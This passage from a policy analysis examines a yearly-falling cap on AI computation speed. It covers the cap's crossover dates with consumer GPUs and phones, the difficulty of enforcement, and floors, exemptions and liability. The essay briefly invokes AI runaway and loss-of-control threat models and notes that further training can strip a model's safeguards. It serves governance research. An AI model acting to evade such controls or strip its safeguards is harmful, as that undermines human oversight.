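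Licensing targets the danger more directly. It can cover a small model that uses little computation, and it exempts a weak one however many people use it. But it requires the same tests to be more thorough. Testers must find everything dangerous that a new system can do, and if they miss something, that system goes on the market. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests as the main trigger for a pause because no test covers a danger that nobody has thought of. An index only requires measuring how much computation a system needs to do things that older models already did, and a mistake makes the cap somewhat too high or too low.

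Another weakness is that a developer can demonstrate a capability only once the system exists, and Aguirre warns that there will then be enormous pressure to use it.

Licences would also need controls on how people run the models. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself. Further training can also remove safeguards built into a model, and a licence doesn't limit a system's speed or the number of copies.

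### Whether computation is a good enough proxy

The choice between an index and licences rests partly on an older dispute about whether governments should regulate computation at all. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler, among the main defenders of regulating it, call training computation the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, add that developers can estimate it before they start training. Aguirre calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy but values it as a hard limit that inspectors can check.

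Ansari reports that the AI researcher Sara Hooker considers the relationship between training computation and risk unstable, and argues that more computation doesn't always mean more risk. Watson, another critic whom Ansari cites, wants a weighted framework that covers other sources of capability. *Data-Centric AI Governance* similarly argues that limits in FLOP may fail to identify which models are risky.

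Erben and colleagues themselves give a good example of the critics' point. A late stage of training taught the open model Tülu 405B to prefer useful answers. This stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They warn that steps using so little compute can strengthen particular abilities much more than the average suggests.

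An inference cap addresses one of these criticisms. Ansari points out that the EU and US training thresholds don't count computation used after training, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ by reasoning longer or trying many answers. A cap on inference limits how much a model can substitute inference for training in this way. It doesn't help with the Tülu example, because the improved model uses no more operations per token than before.

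Indexing the cap corrects for changes over time in what a FLOP can do, but not for differences between systems at the same moment. Two models that run at the same FLOP/s may pose very different risks. Ansari and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore favour using computation as a first filter, then evaluating the models it picks out more closely. In an indexed version, the computation threshold for evaluation would fall as F(t) fell, and a system below the threshold could still need a licence if it had a specific dangerous skill.

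## When a shrinking cap reaches ordinary commercial and personal devices

A cap that falls as fast as efficiency rises eventually drops below the speed of hardware that ordinary companies own, and later below that of a personal computer. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the central estimate, Aguirre's cap would fall to the speed of a single H100 after twelve and a half years.

### Crossover dates

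If the cap starts at C₀ and falls g-fold a year, it reaches hardware with a rated speed of H after

ln(C₀ ÷ H) ÷ ln g years.

The table applies this to a cap on rated capacity. The graphics card is the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card that NVIDIA rates at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The phone is the iPhone 16, whose chip performs 35 trillion operations per second, according to PhoneArena's *Apple introduces two faster, more efficient processors for the iPhone 16 series*.

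| Hardware | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Years at 1.5-fold | Years at 2.5-fold | Years at 3-fold | Years at 7.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 10¹⁸ | 11 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| One H100 | 10¹⁵ | 28 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 32 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 6.5 |
| iPhone 16 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 37 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 |

The dates depend on how the law counts operations in different number formats. With 4-bit numbers, the RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion operations per second, more than an H100 does with 16-bit numbers. If the law counted every operation equally, the cap would reach the card after 12 years at the central rate instead of 14.3. The iPhone's figure is probably for 8-bit operations. If each counted as half a 16-bit operation, the cap would reach the phone about nine months later.

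Devices also get faster while the cap falls. NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2020, the RTX 3090, had about a third of the 5090's 16-bit speed, which implies growth of roughly 28% a year. If growth continued at that rate, the cap would fall to the speed of the then-current top gaming card after about 11 years. Phones may be improving faster. Jon Peddie Research gives an expected speed of 100 trillion operations per second for the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a 2025 phone chip. Apple (2026) advertises that its A20 Pro has twice the AI processing power of the previous generation, and TechSpot's *Apple says new A20 Pro chip can sustain twice the performance* reports 50% more memory bandwidth.

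A cap on operations performed would reach home users later, because a graphics card generating text for one person spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The RTX 5090 reads 1.79 trillion bytes per second. With parameters stored at about 4.5 bits each, that allows roughly 6 trillion operations per second, or 3% of the card's 16-bit speed. At the central rate, the cap would fall to that level after about 18 years, although the card would exceed the cap sooner when processing a long prompt.

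Efficiency gains may well slow down before the cap reaches ordinary devices. By the time it reached the RTX 5090, the same work would have to take about 480,000 times fewer operations than at the start. If smaller models supplied the whole gain, a model with 210,000 parameters would have to do what once took 100 billion. That is about two parameters for each entry in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A cap tied to measured capability would stop falling when the gains stopped, unless the regulator kept adding newer tasks that still needed less and less computation. A cap on a fixed schedule would keep falling after the gains stopped, which would reduce the computation allowed without improving safety.

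### From large providers to home computers

At first the cap would restrict only companies that run a single system on roughly 100,000 H100s. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre calls the plan "minimally invasive" for this reason and expects most buyers of consumer hardware to be "largely unaffected". He also points out that a few large companies design and make nearly all the relevant chips, so governments would need only their cooperation.

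At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the cap would begin to restrict ordinary companies that run their own models, such as a bank that doesn't want to send customer records to an outside provider. Aguirre equates this speed to about 100 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, worth around $5 million. That count is right only for 4-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit arithmetic would take about 440 chips, or $22 million at the same price. Many large companies and some universities could afford either number of chips.

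After ten years at the central rate, the limit would be about ten H100s, which would affect small firms and research groups with one or two servers and, soon after, owners of powerful personal computers. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's 16-bit speed, and the cap would fall by that factor in less than two years. Consumers would be unaffected at first mainly because they own one card rather than thousands.

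As the cap shrinks, the number of places to inspect grows. Suppose the world had 10 million H100s. They could form at most 100 clusters of 100,000 chips, or 10,000 clusters of 1,000. If the cap were set at the speed of one chip, every chip would be a possible violation.

### Open models on consumer hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A Qwen3 model with 31 billion parameters, released in late July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, while OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier, had scored 52. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the Qwen3 model fits only after quantization. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so these models may lag somewhat further behind in real use.

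That is still the latest estimate for consumer cards in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research that runs to late October 2026. Newer estimates cover open models of any size, and the best of those are usually too large for a gaming card. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, it put the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This fits the suspicion that public tests overstate the abilities of open models.

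Better models can make the same computer much more useful. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracked the best open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. From May 2024 to May 2026, the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, while the best model's score on Artificial Analysis' index rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but twice the score on such an index doesn't mean twice the intelligence. The newer model, DeepSeek-V4's Flash version, fits only when most of it is compressed to about 2 bits per parameter, and the score of 47 may be for the uncompressed model.

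According to Android Authority's *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device* (2026), Qualcomm says its next phone chip will run mixture-of-experts models with up to 30 billion parameters. That is about the size of the Qwen3 model that needed a gaming card in 2025. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 17 gigabytes, more memory than most phones have today.

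These lags matter more for dangers that a single copy of a model can pose than for those that require many copies. If a model learns a dangerous skill that one copy can use, home computers may be able to run a similar model within a year or so, while the cap wouldn't reach those computers for another decade. A cap limits how many copies run together and how fast they work, which helps against a runaway in AI research but does little to stop one person from misusing one model.

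### Enforcing the cap on more and more hardware

Violations would quickly get easier to hide, because exceeding the cap would take far fewer gaming cards. At the start, someone pooling RTX 5090s would need about 480,000 of them to exceed the cap, at a cost of about $1.2 billion. After five years at the central rate, about 4,900 cards would be enough, at a cost of $12 million. After ten years, 50 cards would be enough, and they would cost $125,000 and fit in a garage. Slow connections between the cards would waste some of their speed, but separate copies of a small model hardly need to exchange data.

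Scher and Thiergart note that cryptocurrency miners already pool consumer hardware. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice large pools of consumer cards used for AI. That seems reasonable for thousands of cards but not for 50. They think inspectors might, in the best case, need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres, but that a treaty would more likely have to cover much more computation over time. They were writing mainly about training. Inference is harder to monitor because inspectors have to account for every running copy of a model, and a small model runs on a laptop.

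More inspections also mean more intrusion. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe on privacy, and that monitoring military data centres could create security risks. A security camera that confirms chips stay in a building is much less intrusive than rerunning part of a customer's work, which reveals what the customer was doing. Scher and Thiergart think the dangers of AI would outweigh such drawbacks in most cases.

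Chips could enforce part of the cap themselves. Aguirre suggests that each chip carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. But such a list can't slow down a single chip, so it would not be enough once the cap drops below one chip's speed. The regulator would then need a speed limit inside each device. Many phones already have secure hardware that accepts only approved operating systems, so manufacturers could probably add a speed limit too. They, or a government, would control how fast people could run programs on their own devices.

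A cap on the rate of AI computation would also have to distinguish AI from other uses of the same hardware. NVIDIA's gaming cards already run a transformer to sharpen the picture in games, which is inference if the term is read literally. The company expects all games to use AI for rendering eventually.

Chips already sold are a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fitting existing AI chips with a secure processor in a tamper-proof case would take one to three years, and that replacing most of the stock with more secure chips would take two to five. Their estimates are for data centres, and it would be hard to do the same to millions of home computers. Replacement helps at first, since Epoch AI found that NVIDIA's new flagship chips make up most of its installed computing power within three years of release. But old chips become more of a concern as the cap falls. An H100 that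 a company sold second-hand in the first year would have a hundred-thousandth of the computing power allowed at that time, but would reach the limit on its own twelve and a half years later.

Downloaded models are even harder to recall, because anyone can copy them. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to monitor inference is to keep a model's parameters inside a few well-guarded data centres, but this is impossible once the developer has published them. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, therefore calls for strong restrictions on which models developers may release. It acknowledges an "acute tension" between spreading control of AI widely and keeping it safe.

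### Floors, exemptions and expiry dates

The simplest way to spare ordinary users is to set a floor, a speed below which no cap applies. The cap then falls only until it reaches the floor, and afterwards loosens like any fixed cap. With a floor at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the central rate, the effective cap would hold steady for five years, but would be about 100 times its starting value after ten. A floor at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would hold it steady for ten years, but would bring every organisation with more than about ten H100s under the rules. A floor at the speed of one H100 would hold it steady for another two and a half years, but inspectors would have to look for very small clusters.

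A floor also gives companies a reason to split one large system into many small ones, and inspectors would have to find the connections between them. Governments could instead exempt whole types of chip. US export controls define advanced AI chips by their performance, performance relative to size, or whether the seller markets them for data centres. Scher and Thiergart note that officials have already had to revise those criteria, and that future consumer chips might do work that now needs specialised chips.

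Exemptions for narrow or passive systems depend on what a system does. Aguirre thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a model that only answers questions is passive. He would relax liability for such systems, but a government could go further and exempt them from the cap too. This would change little for photo classifiers and many other narrow systems, which need far less computation than even a very low cap allows. Scientific models that need far more computation would benefit more.

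The drawback is that inspectors could no longer rely on counting chips. They would also have to examine the software, because a short program that passes a passive model's answers to other tools can turn the model into an agent. An exemption for passive systems would therefore be easy to abuse on a home computer, where nobody sees which programs the owner adds.

Liability rules don't require inspections. Under Aguirre's plan, the makers and hosts of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm those systems caused even if they had been careful. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system involves little computation or is weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe enough. It would then usually pay only if it was at fault. This spares small companies the cost of constant monitoring. But courts act after the damage, and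 a small company or a private person couldn't pay for a catastrophe. The rule covers those who create, provide or host a model, not end users, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home is arguably both host and user.

A safe harbour set in FLOP/s would loosen over time, as a fixed cap does. Lowering it each year would keep its effect constant, but would gradually exclude the small companies it was meant to protect.

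Governments could also set the cap to expire before it reached ordinary users unless legislators renewed it. The danger is a sudden jump in computation when the cap ends. If a cap that had fallen for five years at the central rate expired, a company that still had 100,000 H100s could immediately run a system with 100 times the effective computation of the original limit. Companies would have reason to prepare for the expiry and to lobby against renewal. Raising the limit in stages would avoid the jump but would need continued oversight.

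### Whether the time is worth the burden

Aguirre thinks computation caps would give governments "valuable time" to build licensing systems and safety institutions, even if the caps become harder to maintain. The EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. At the central rate, a falling cap would take five years to reach 1,000 H100s, so governments could pass a comparable law while only large clusters needed inspection. At 7.5-fold a year, governments would have a little over two years, which is probably too short. Secure chips would also take years to become common, so an early cap could cover the period before other controls are ready.

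He also argues that building superintelligence too early is a worse mistake than waiting too long, because people may lose control for good, while waiting delays the benefits. He accepts that slower medical progress is "a real cost", and it would fall most heavily on people who die before a cure arrives. The argument is strong if the chance of a runaway is substantial and the cap lowers it, but weaker if developers outside the agreement continue at full speed.

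The best argument against the cap is that, as it keeps falling, it covers more people who pose no threat, while the few who do can hide more easily. After ten years, 50 gaming cards could exceed the limit, so the people obeying it would mostly be those who had never meant any harm. People would keep using old chips and downloaded models whatever the law said. The rules would also hold back a growing amount of useful work. After five years, a company held to a constant effective cap would get about a hundredth of the computation that a fixed cap would have allowed.

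Enforcement could also be dangerous. Aguirre concedes that within a country his scheme looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation", though he considers that much safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI. His defence is easier to accept when officials supervise a few companies than when they can limit every personal computer. A government with that power could use it against political opponents, and would have little reason to give it up if the danger from AI passed.

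The objections are much weaker in the first few years, when the cap covers only very large clusters and a violator would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. They become hard to answer when the cap falls to between 1,000 and 10 H100s, which at the central rate happens between the fifth and tenth years. Setting a floor in that range would avoid most of the burden on ordinary users. But systems below it would become steadily more capable, so governments would need licensing or some other protection in place by the time the cap reached the floor.
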